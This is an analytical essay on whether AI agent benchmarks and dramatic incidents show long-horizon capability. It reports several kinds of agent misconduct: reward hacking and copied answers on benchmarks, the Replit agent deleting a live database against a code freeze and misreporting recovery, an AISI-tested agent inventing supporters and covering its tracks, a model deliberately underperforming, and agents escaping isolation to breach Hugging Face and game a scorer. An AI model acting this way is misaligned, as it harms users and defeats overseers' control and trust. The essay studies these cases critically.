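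Shao and colleagues audited all 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering tasks, and found an exposed shortcut in 24 of them. In eight, the agent could see something the task should have withheld, which the researchers call hidden state. In eleven, the evaluation pipeline could give credit for something other than the intended work. In four, the answer was public, and in one, the test material was too predictable.

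The paper's abstract describes this result as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks, which is more than the audit showed. The audit found faults in 24 of 36 tasks, and agents exploited those faults in a smaller number of runs. On two of the exposed tasks that the paper describes in detail, the agent didn't use the shortcut and wrote a genuine solution. On another, the records don't show whether the agent used it. The researchers did confirm one case in which an agent that was supposed to search for an efficient sorting method submitted a published one and got full marks.

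The evidence of inflated scores is stronger for Frontier Science, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific research tasks. Shao and colleagues examined 494 passing runs by two models and judged 331 (67%) misleading, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the task and copied from it. The rates were similar for the two models, at 65% and 70%, so the problem is probably with the benchmark rather than with either model. Runs that closely matched the source paper scored 0.85 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.40 for the rest.

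Other benchmarks had much lower rates of misleading runs, none above 22%. Five had no misleading runs, although four of those were internal test suites rather than public benchmarks. For another five, the researchers checked only runs that already seemed suspicious, so those rates can't be applied to the whole benchmark.

Some scores were wrong even though the agent had not tried to game the scoring. In one run, an agent was asked to summarize a book chapter. It read the chapter but stopped without writing the summary, and its empty submission received full marks.

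### What pushes a score down

An agent may fail a task because of an obstacle that has little to do with the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, a website's rate limit or a badly designed button. In a real project, a colleague could deal with it in a minute, but evaluators can't supervise hundreds of runs that closely.

Under30CEO reports that safety filters also lowered some models' GDPx scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. These scores fairly measure what a customer would get, but they understate what the same models could do with the filters off.

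A score can also be too low because the agent ran out of budget on a task it could have finished. Long tasks can be expensive to run, so benchmark designers choose cheaper tasks or set smaller budgets. Kapoor and colleagues report that an Anthropic experiment in which agents built a compiler cost about $20,000. Repeating it 100 times would cost about $2 million. A weak scaffold, the software around the model, can also lower a strong model's score. Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

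Some benchmark tasks are broken. Shao and colleagues found an AutoLab task whose inconsistent files could force a score of zero whatever the agent did. SemiAnalysis flagged nearly half the tasks in a popular coding benchmark as broken in a quality check, and the benchmark behind the July 2026 incident also contained impossible tasks. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible, a perfect agent can legitimately score at most 90%. An agent that scores 94% has passed at least four tasks in ways the designers didn't intend, so a very high score on such a benchmark is a reason to read the transcripts.

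Even a sound benchmark can give the wrong impression if it reports an average and the reader wants to know the best an agent can do. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that succeeds 12% of the time would have a 92% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The 92% figure matters more to people who design safeguards, especially if an attacker can easily try again after a failure. But this calculation overstates the chance of success when an agent fails a particular task every time, as METR found that agents often do, because more attempts don't help. It also assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt. That is easy if a program either runs or crashes, but much harder if the agent has produced 20 plausible investment memos.

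### Why longer tasks have the same faults

Adding longer tasks to a benchmark, as METR did in November, doesn't make its scores more valid. AutoLab's tasks are long, and two thirds of them contained exposed shortcuts. Shao and colleagues argue that each step towards realism gives agents more to see and change, and therefore more ways to earn a score without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

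Incidental obstacles are also more likely to end a longer run. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each hour of meeting a fault in the test environment that ends the run. Even if it never made a mistake of its own, it would finish a one-hour task 98% of the time but a 40-hour task only about 45% of the time (0.98 to the power 40).

A single pass or fail also becomes less informative as tasks get longer, which is why many researchers now score the intermediate steps too, as AISI did. Chen and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on the same idea of progress that evaluators use to score them, a mistake in that idea will affect both training and scoring, and the scores won't reveal it.

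### How agents break down as tasks lengthen

Wang, Bai and colleagues took simple tasks and deliberately made them longer, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and plotted success against length for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Both models are well behind the current best, so the lengths at which they failed are out of date, but how they failed may still be informative.

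Success generally held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on websites and later in operating systems and databases, while the robot tasks got much harder from the start. If every added step carried the same independent 10% risk of failure, success would fall from 90% to 81% to 73%, with the biggest losses at the beginning. A level stretch followed by a sharp drop suggests instead that the later steps were riskier.

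Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute much of this to bad planning and poor memory. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments section of a database. Much later, while tidying up, the agent proposes deleting an index there, although the instruction is still in its history. An agent can follow such an instruction in a ten-minute test and break it on the second day of a project, so short tasks may never reveal the problem.

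The evidence for what caused the drop is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself. A language model classified the failures, using categories on which two human experts had only partly agreed. They scored 0.61 for agreement on 40 runs, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the tasks may also not have been long in the relevant sense. The researchers recommend lengthening website and robot work by joining independent tasks, but by METR's criterion a string of independent tasks is still short. For operating-system and database work, they favour inserting steps that the agent can't skip, so those results are more relevant to long projects.

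They also found that the gap between the two models shrank once both were failing most tasks, except on the robot tasks. Models of different ability can therefore get similar scores when a benchmark's tasks are too long for them, as well as when the tasks are too short and the benchmark is saturated.

### High scores and rejected work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested agents on its own staff's work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a first round with six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

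Agents that scored 65% may have done less than 65% of the job if the criteria they met were the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone would have to notice the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions, which might take more time than the agent saved.

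The agents did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Benchmarks consist mostly of clearly defined work, so this difference could explain much of why agents score high on benchmarks but still have their work rejected.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short despite having the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

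These are a few tasks at one organisation with high standards, and the way they were selected makes the agents look worse than they are. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the first round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents can do, agents will keep failing all the remaining tasks, however much of Epoch's work they have taken over.

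Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue more broadly that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks. It reports that the length of real work tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but nobody held the tasks constant. Employees who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks, which would keep the success rate down even as the agents improved.

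A model may also be better at getting high grades than at understanding a request. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is excellent at very hard problems and very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wanted. He bases this judgement partly on users' mostly negative reactions, and not on a controlled test. If he is right, benchmarks that use AI graders will overrate the model more than those that run the finished program and check the result.

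### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Part of the gap between scores and real work comes from reporting accuracy alone. Rabanser and colleagues, whose measure of consistency appeared earlier, also measure how well an agent copes when something goes wrong. They run the tasks under normal conditions, run them again with faults such as failing tools, and compute

R(fault) = min(accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, 1).

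An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% has a ratio of 0.75, while one that drops from 40% to 38% has a ratio of 0.95, even though it succeeds less often under both conditions. A buyer therefore needs to see the accuracy as well as the ratio.

They also measure how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The score is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 jobs, so their accuracy is the same. If the first scores 1, all its failures are among the 30 jobs about which it was least confident, and a manager could find them by checking only those 30. If the second scores 0.5, its confidence is no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and the manager would have to check all 100 jobs to be sure of finding every failure.

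For agents that act on outside systems or keep memories, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends also measuring how well they recover from failures and how well people can govern them. It warns that a few agent failures are catastrophic, though most are harmless. A test with a few dozen runs could easily miss the catastrophic ones.

Some developers now publish figures that reflect consistency. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy could have been from 62.5%, if it got the remaining questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. The average is more useful to an analyst who will ask each question once, while the stricter figure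 is more useful to a firm that plans to run the same analysis every month.

### What benchmarks are still good for

Kapoor and colleagues cite Donoho's view that the shared targets benchmarks give researchers were the "secret sauce" behind fifty years of progress in machine learning. When two groups run the same tasks under the same rules, they can compare results and check each other's work. Broken tasks and errors in METR's human times affect every model, so they distort a comparison less than a single score. Shortcuts are a more serious problem for comparisons because one model may use them more than another.

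Outsiders can also inspect a public benchmark and find its faults. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch had reviewed eight more benchmarks by late October. It verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four. Those results are discouraging, but nobody could review a company's private impression that its agents work well in the same way.

A benchmark that the best models have saturated is still useful for measuring cost. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology did. To measure that decline, researchers need a fixed level of performance, which can be one that the best models passed long ago. Buyers can also compare the costs of current models with similar scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*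 reports that the cheaper Sol came within half a point of Astra on a coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost.

OpenAI also reports that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. These missing tasks are unlikely to explain Astra's lead, because Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on them than on the rest to make up the 5.5 points.

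## Whether one dramatic failure can show a capability

For all their faults, benchmarks come with a list of tasks and a count of attempts. Incidents usually come with neither, but people still draw large conclusions from them. In his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and a stress test of another agent. He concludes that an agent can take a goal, make a plan, adjust it when it runs into trouble and coordinate over time. These are all parts of long-horizon capability. He may be right about those agents, but the drama of the events isn't enough to support the conclusion. It needs four premises:

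1. The event happened as reported.
2. It required many steps, each depending on earlier ones.
3. The agent carried those steps, rather than people, luck or an unusually easy environment.
4. What the agent did once under those conditions, it can do again and elsewhere.

If all four are true, the agent has long-horizon capability, at least for work of that kind. An incident can be serious even if any of them is false. The Replit case of July 2025, in which a coding agent deleted a customer's live database, is a good test case because both the customer and the company described it in public.

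### Whether the event happened as reported

Replit is a platform where users describe the software they want in ordinary language and an agent writes it. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, had been building an app there for about nine days when the agent deleted his database, even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing. His company reported on SaaStr that it lost 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirming that the agent deleted data from the production database. Replit had a strong incentive to deny this if it could, so we can be confident that the deletion happened.

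The rest of the story is less certain, because much of it comes from the agent's own messages, which Lemkin published as screenshots. In one, the agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had been building the app for little more than a week. It also told him he could not restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that he tried the platform's rollback function anyway and it worked. The agent's account of how it deleted the data could also be wrong.

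Some details also differ between accounts. According to SaaStr, the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters not to change the code. In The Register, Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings follows a description of a different problem, that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't reconstruct what he told the agent and when.

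Doubts like these apply to most incidents, since the people who publicise them are rarely neutral and seldom release everything. But we can use part of an account without accepting all of it. Masad's confirmation is enough to show that an agent can delete a live database, but to show that an agent carried out a long chain of actions, we need a record of those actions rather than a chief executive's post or the agent's own summary.

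### Whether it took many dependent steps

heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent's message that it had run one database command without permission after the database appeared empty. The other accounts refer to "commands" in the plural. If the database already looked empty before the command, something earlier may have removed the data, and the screenshots don't settle the matter. Still, none of these accounts describes a long series of actions leading to the loss.

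As in the invented case of a database deleted after a nine-hour session, any agent with the same access could have caused this outcome without doing the earlier work. At the time, Replit used a single database for previewing, testing and running an app, so a command issued during development could reach live data. Lemkin's company writes that it had never imagined this was possible.

In Mollick's other, very different example, the UK AI Security Institute gave an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge and internet access. The agent submitted harmful code to an unrelated software project and found that a person would have to approve it. It then invented people to argue for approval, and when somebody noticed, it tried to make its earlier activity look innocent. The agent had a reason to invent supporters only because the code needed approval, and it had something to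 cover up only because it had submitted the code.

According to Mollick, the test did no actual harm, whereas Lemkin temporarily lost real data and, by his own estimate, about 100 hours of work. The test, though less harmful, is therefore better evidence that an agent can carry out dependent steps. It is still limited evidence of long-horizon capability, because a skilled person might have done the same things in an afternoon.

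Causing great harm does require skill when the target is well defended, so we have to judge the harm against the defences. Within days of the incident, Replit announced that it would automatically separate development databases from production ones and restrict the agent to development databases by default. If an agent emptied a customer's production database after that change, the loss would be the same, but the agent might have needed several connected steps to cause it.

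### Whether the agent did the work

Researchers studying animals have also misjudged who was responsible for an impressive result. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems covertly pursue their own goals with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which looked like evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. Her trainers and others recorded the most impressive feats without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance.

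The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast, but when he documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the appropriate signs. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, had similarly been responding to its trainer's breathing. One of Nim's longer "sentences" consisted of 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange. Terrace considered a simpler explanation for these, which was that Nim might have learned that signing almost at random would eventually bring a treat.

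Agents can benefit from the same kinds of help and luck. A user who writes "are you sure it's that server?" after each mistake may be doing the hardest part of the work. An agent that tries 500 things without much of a plan may find one that works. Kapoor and colleagues warn that headline results can overstate an agent's autonomy unless researchers carefully document every human intervention. Lemkin gave the Replit agent instructions throughout the project, so even the 100 hours of building before the deletion are evidence of what he and the agent could do together.

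On the other hand, everyone relies on some help from their surroundings. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet has still prepared the accounts. If an agent finds a password in an unprotected file and then does two days of connected work inside a system, the password explains only how it got in. So when an agent has an easy environment or a person's help, its success shows only what it can do under those conditions. Luck is a more serious problem, because a lucky agent would usually fail if it tried again under the same conditions.

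### Whether it could happen again, and elsewhere

Philosophers have long argued about whether a lucky success shows an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Kenny thinks the player lacks the ability to hit it. Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, disagrees. He imagines a child who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws, and argues that if she tries at 3 pm and succeeds, she was able to hit it at 3 pm.

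This disagreement matters less for agents than it may seem. Mandelkern defends a claim about specific ability, the ability to do something on a particular occasion. He thinks everyone will agree that doing something once doesn't show a general ability to do it. Boylan (2021), in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, rejects the principle that Mandelkern defends, but accepts that someone who succeeded in the past was able to succeed then. Both views let us conclude from an incident that the agent was able to do what it did at the time, but neither gives us grounds to expect that it would usually succeed.

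Repeating an action also doesn't show that an agent can do it in other circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a distinction between global abilities, which people can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, and local ones, which they can exercise in only a few. An agent that empties a database every time it tries, but only if the database is unprotected, has a reliable but local ability.

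In another of Kenny's examples, he can pick a card that is either red or black from a pack whenever someone asks, but he can't pick a red one on request. Similarly, an agent that attacks 500 companies and gets into one has shown that it could get into one of the 500. Its chance of getting into a particular company named beforehand might be very small.

Agents are easier to study than darts players in one respect, because investigators can often restart the same model in the same scaffold on the same task and see whether it succeeds again. METR's results for its GPT-5 agent give some reason to expect that it will. As we saw, the agent had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and it always succeeded on another third and always failed on the rest. Suppose that it has an even chance on each of the mixed tasks. If it succeeds at a task chosen at random from all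 the tasks near its time horizon, its chance of succeeding at the same task again is about 83%, compared with 50% for a different task chosen at random from the same set.

The 83% figure depends on choosing the task before seeing the result. People hear about incidents because of how they turned out, so a success in a reported incident doesn't support the same inference.

### What one success among 10,000 runs can establish

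An incident can be an existence proof, meaning it shows that something is possible under the conditions in which it happened. How much more we can learn from it depends on how many attempts there were.

Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times and announces that it did something remarkable in at least one run. The company doesn't say how many other runs succeeded. If the runs are independent and each has a probability p of success, all N runs fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the formula for repeated benchmark attempts applies again:

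P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With N = 10,000 runs and a success rate of 50%, the chance that every run fails is 0.5^10,000, which has about 3,000 zeros after the decimal point, so at least one success is practically certain. With a success rate of 0.1%, which is Susie's rate at darts, the chance that every run fails is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000, so at least one success is still almost certain, at 99.995%. With a success rate of one in ten million, the chance of at least one success is only about 0.1%.

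The likelihood ratio compares two possible success rates by dividing the probability of the evidence under one by its probability under the other. For 50% against 0.1%, the ratio is 1.00005. The announcement gives us practically no reason to prefer either rate, because an agent with either one would almost certainly have produced it. For 50% against one in ten million, the ratio is about 1,000, because an agent that succeeds once in ten million tries probably would not have produced the announcement.

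To combine this with what we believed before, we multiply the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio. If we had considered the three rates equally likely, we would now give the 50% and 0.1% rates a probability of about one half each, and the one-in-ten-million rate about 0.05%. But someone who had considered the one-in-ten-million rate 1,000 times more probable than the 50% rate would now consider the two rates about equally probable.

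The announcement therefore refutes the claim that the agent cannot do the task at all. It is also strong evidence against extremely low success rates. With 10,000 runs, any rate below about one in 195,000 would have given less than a 5% chance of a success. But any rate above about one in 3,300 would have given at least a 95% chance, so the announcement provides almost no evidence about where the rate lies between one in 3,300 and 100%. It does not support the conclusion that the agent can usually do the task.

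### If the company publishes the count

The conclusion changes completely if the company adds that exactly one run succeeded. The probability of exactly one success is

P(exactly one success) = N · p · (1 − p)^(N − 1).

The table compares the two announcements for 10,000 independent runs.

| True success rate | Chance of at least one success | Chance of exactly one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | practically 100% | practically 0 |
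| 0.1% | 99.995% | 0.045% |
| 0.01% | 63% | 37% |
| One in ten million | 0.1% | 0.1% |

This result rules out a success rate of 50%, which would have produced about 5,000 successes. Even 0.1% fits poorly, since it would have produced about ten. The best-fitting rate is one in 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 395,000 to one in 1,800. If the company had instead counted 5,000 successes, we would know that the rate was very close to 50%, even though the dramatic transcript could be the same.

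### If nobody knows the number of attempts

The public often doesn't know how many attempts there were. The table below gives the likelihood ratio for a 50% success rate against a 0.1% success rate, when all we know is that at least one of N independent runs succeeded.

| Number of runs | Likelihood ratio, 50% against 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500 |
| 100 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.00005 |

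One success in a single planned attempt is strong evidence that the success rate is well above 0.1%, but one or more successes in 10,000 attempts are no evidence of that. If we don't know N, we have to average over its possible values. Suppose we think it equally likely that the company made one attempt or 10,000. The probability of the announcement is then 75% if the success rate is 50%, and about 50% if the rate is 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, compared with 500 if we knew there was one attempt and about 1 if we knew there were 10,000. The possibility that the company made many attempts therefore makes the announcement much weaker evidence.

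Even deciding what counts as an attempt can be hard. Nobody specified in advance that deleting a database was the event to look for. If an agent had emailed every customer or bought a thousand domain names, people would have written about that instead. The attempts therefore include every run in which the agent could have done something newsworthy, and most of those runs have no public record.

### If the runs are not independent

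The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which was not true in the July 2026 incident. Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments shared messages and that 700 joined the attack.

Shared information can make a rare success look common. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of solving a problem alone. The chance that at least one of them solves it is 63%. If that agent can send its solution to the others, all 1,000 may succeed. An observer who counted 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs would put the success rate near 100%, although an agent working alone would succeed only 0.1% of the time.

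Agents that share their work can also do things that each would be unlikely to do alone. Suppose a problem has four steps, and each agent has a 10% chance of completing any given step. An agent working alone has a one in 10,000 chance of completing all four, and if 100 agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 1%. If those 100 agents can pass finished steps to each other, each step needs only one agent to complete it, and the group's chance of solving the problem is over 99.9%. Such a success would be good evidence of what the group can do but weak evidence about a single agent.

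Runs can also be dependent without any communication. Suppose the 10,000 runs consisted of 100 batches, and something about each batch's setup made its runs all succeed or all fail. There would then be only 100 independent trials. With a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of any success would be about 10% instead of 99.995%. This dependence would make the announcement better evidence of a high success rate, because there would have been fewer independent chances for a lucky result. Whether dependence strengthens or weakens the evidence depends on how the runs affected each other and whether the claim is about one agent or the group.

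### Why a failure shows less than a success

One success shows that an agent can do something under at least one set of conditions, but one failure doesn't show that it can't, because it might succeed on another attempt or under other conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt. We would not conclude that the golfer lacks the ability to make such putts, only that the golfer doesn't always make them.

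Likelihood ratios also show the difference. In a single planned attempt, a success is 500 times more likely if the agent's success rate is 50% than if it is 0.1%. A failure is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 50%, because agents with either rate fail often. If the two possible rates are instead 99.9% and 50%, a failure is 500 times more likely at 50%, while a success is only about twice as likely at 99.9%. A firm that needs near-perfect reliability can therefore learn a lot from a single failure, but someone who wants to know whether an agent can do a task at all learns much more from a single success.

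Repeated failures are stronger evidence, but only about the conditions under which they occurred. An agent with a 50% success rate would have about a one in a thousand chance of failing ten times in a row. But all ten failures might have the same cause in the evaluators' elicitation, which is their effort to get the agent's best performance through its scaffold, prompts, budget and help with incidental obstacles. For example, an agent without a tool it needs will fail the eleventh attempt as well.

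The Replit agent's false statement about recovering the data may be an example of poor elicitation. According to TechTarget, Masad explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The Stack reports that Replit's quick-start guide stated that a rollback would also reverse changes to the database. An agent that could consult that guide might have given Lemkin the right answer, so the wrong answer doesn't show that the underlying model was incapable of helping someone restore a database.

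An agent may also fail a test that it could have passed. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, then told it that they would not deploy it if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. Summerfield and colleagues consider much of the research on such behaviour too weak to support strong claims about what AI systems are trying to do. Even so, the drop shows that the lower score understated what the model could do.

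### Botched work and competent pursuit of an unwanted aim

An incident is a failure for the people who wanted something else, but the agent may have done the unwanted thing well or badly. An agent that deletes a database because it misunderstands a command has made a mistake. An agent that sets out to delete a database, finds that it lacks permission, obtains that permission and then deletes the database has overcome an obstacle. The owner suffers the same loss in both cases, but only the second is evidence of ability.

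The deletion of Lemkin's database looks more like a mistake. The agent said it ran the command because the database already appeared empty. It also wrote that it had "panicked", but we have no reason to think the word describes what produced the command. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent was working towards a deletion or would have looked for another way to delete the data if the command had failed.

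Other parts of Lemkin's story are harder to classify. He accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and SaaStr also describes an attempt to conceal the deletion. If the agent was trying to hide its errors, it was pursuing an unwanted aim, but not very competently, since it confirmed the deletion when Lemkin asked. An agent can also fake test results because it produces whatever looks like a finished job, without intending to deceive anyone. Assuming deception without ruling this out would be similar to the error Nim's trainers made when they took his signing for language without ruling out the simpler explanation that he signed until he got what he wanted.

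The most useful evidence that an agent is competently pursuing a goal is how it responds to obstacles. In the Mythos 5 test, when the agent found that a person had to approve its code, it switched to another approach that served the same goal. If it had still invented supporters with no approval step in place, we would have less reason to think it was adapting its plan. Investigators can sometimes check this by restarting the agent with one obstacle changed.

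Even when an agent pursues a goal competently, it demonstrates only the abilities it used. An agent that spends two days getting into a system it was supposed to leave alone has shown that it can sustain that kind of work for two days, but not that it could have completed the accounting task its employer gave it.

An agent can also work competently and make a serious mistake in the same run. If it wrongly deletes an archive after two days of sound, connected work, the evidence of long-horizon capability is that earlier work, which a news story about the deletion might not mention.

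## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as evidence

In July 2026 OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. Over several days, about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, mostly to look for information about how the benchmark scored their work. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to mislead the scoring.

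There is little doubt that this happened. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible, which was embarrassing for a company that sells agents. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. On the same day, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation, but they agree on the main course of events. The other three premises need more care.

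### Work that continued for days

The intrusion took many steps that depended on earlier ones. On 9 July, one agent asked the others for help in reaching a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. A second agent responded and obtained access to some accounts the next morning. About 19 hours later, the same agent made the next major advance, which a third agent used that afternoon to get inside Hugging Face's servers. Nobody could have assigned these steps to separate workers at the start, so by METR's criterion the intrusion was a single long task rather than many short ones.

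The agents also divided the work. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. When they sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. During the intrusion itself, agents often specialised, and a few coordinated the rest.

Some work outlasted the agent that began it. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer's reasoning shows that it skipped an inspection because, according to the notes, its predecessor had already done it. The newcomer then became the coordinator that sent out those hundreds of assignments.

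Agents also revised their ideas when the evidence went against them. Their computing environments sometimes restarted without warning, and an early suggestion was that memory errors were the cause. That suggestion lost support when agents reported that their environments had restarted without heavy memory use. Later an agent set up automatic logging to collect better data. Other agents were less careful. One wrongly predicted the time of the next restart from very little evidence and told a team to prepare for it.

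We can't tell from this how long the task was in METR's sense, because nobody timed people on it or estimated how long a skilled team would need. We know only the elapsed time. The main board was active for just over three days before most of the important agents stopped running early on 12 July. The intrusion intensified less than 21 hours before that, so many of the 700 participants spent only part of a day on it.

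We can't get the length from counts of actions either. Greyling's *Hugging Face & OpenAI Security Incident* reports more than 17,000 recorded actions over a weekend. If 700 agents took them, that is an average of about 24 each. But the same total could come from a few agents doing long, connected work and hundreds of others repeating what those few had found.

### What the agents had in their favour

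No person guided the agents towards Hugging Face. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* distinguishes the case on this basis from two earlier ones involving Anthropic's Claude. In one, people directed the operation, and in the other, a simulated user had told Claude to break out of its test environment. The ExploitGym instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. This case therefore avoids the difficulty we had with the Replit agent, whose user gave it instructions throughout the project.

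The agents' circumstances did help them. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products, and its systems for monitoring agents' reasoning did not cover this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. With monitoring in place, the same agents might have got no further than the message board. The agents that drove the incident also had unusually large reasoning budgets, and OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings. The agents still did the work themselves, but any description of the abilities they showed should include these conditions.

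Hugging Face was a working company with its own defences, not a test designed to be solvable, and the agents needed some previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face eventually locked the agents out, on 13 July, whereas AISI's simulated network had no active defenders. The incident is therefore more realistic evidence than AISI's test, though AISI can say how many runs it made and how many succeeded.

Luck is harder to assess because the public accounts describe the successful steps in detail but omit how many agents tried and failed at each one. Without those numbers, we can't tell whether a typical agent had a good chance of finding the next step or whether the group needed hundreds of tries.

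### One agent or the group

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group of agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. Their best reason is that some experiments could end the run of the agent that performed them, so only other agents could use the result. In one early case, an agent agreed to try a risky procedure and said it would report back. It never did, and within ten minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

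As in the invented archive search, the capability behind those achievements therefore belongs to the whole system rather than to a single agent. Here the system was the agents and the message board, which stored their notes and let later agents continue earlier work.

Some of the evidence does concern individual agents. One agent made two of the key advances, 19 hours apart, and may have spent most of that time working towards the second. But the published account describes only a few moments of its run, so it may also have spent the time on other things. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, but as we saw, a long run may contain little progress.

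The number of participants is even weaker evidence about individual agents. At first, about 20% of the agents on the board took part in the intrusion. After one agent confirmed an important step, the share rose quickly to over 90%, and some of those agents may have helped only briefly. In a separate project, at least a dozen agents did the development and nearly a hundred reproduced the result. Because agents could copy what others had found, we can't count each of the 700 participants as separate evidence that an agent can break into a company.

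OpenAI could separate the group's ability from that of its individual members by giving the same tasks and budgets to agents that really are isolated and seeing which milestones they reach. Wijk and colleagues had no such comparison. They found their main set of transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, so it left out the tens of thousands that had not. They acknowledge in a footnote that, without further experiments, it is hard to know how difficult some milestones were.

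### Three days on a check that did not exist

By 13 July the agents had not achieved their main goal, which was to find a general way to make the scorer accept their answers even when a task was impossible. Wijk and colleagues add that they can't easily tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

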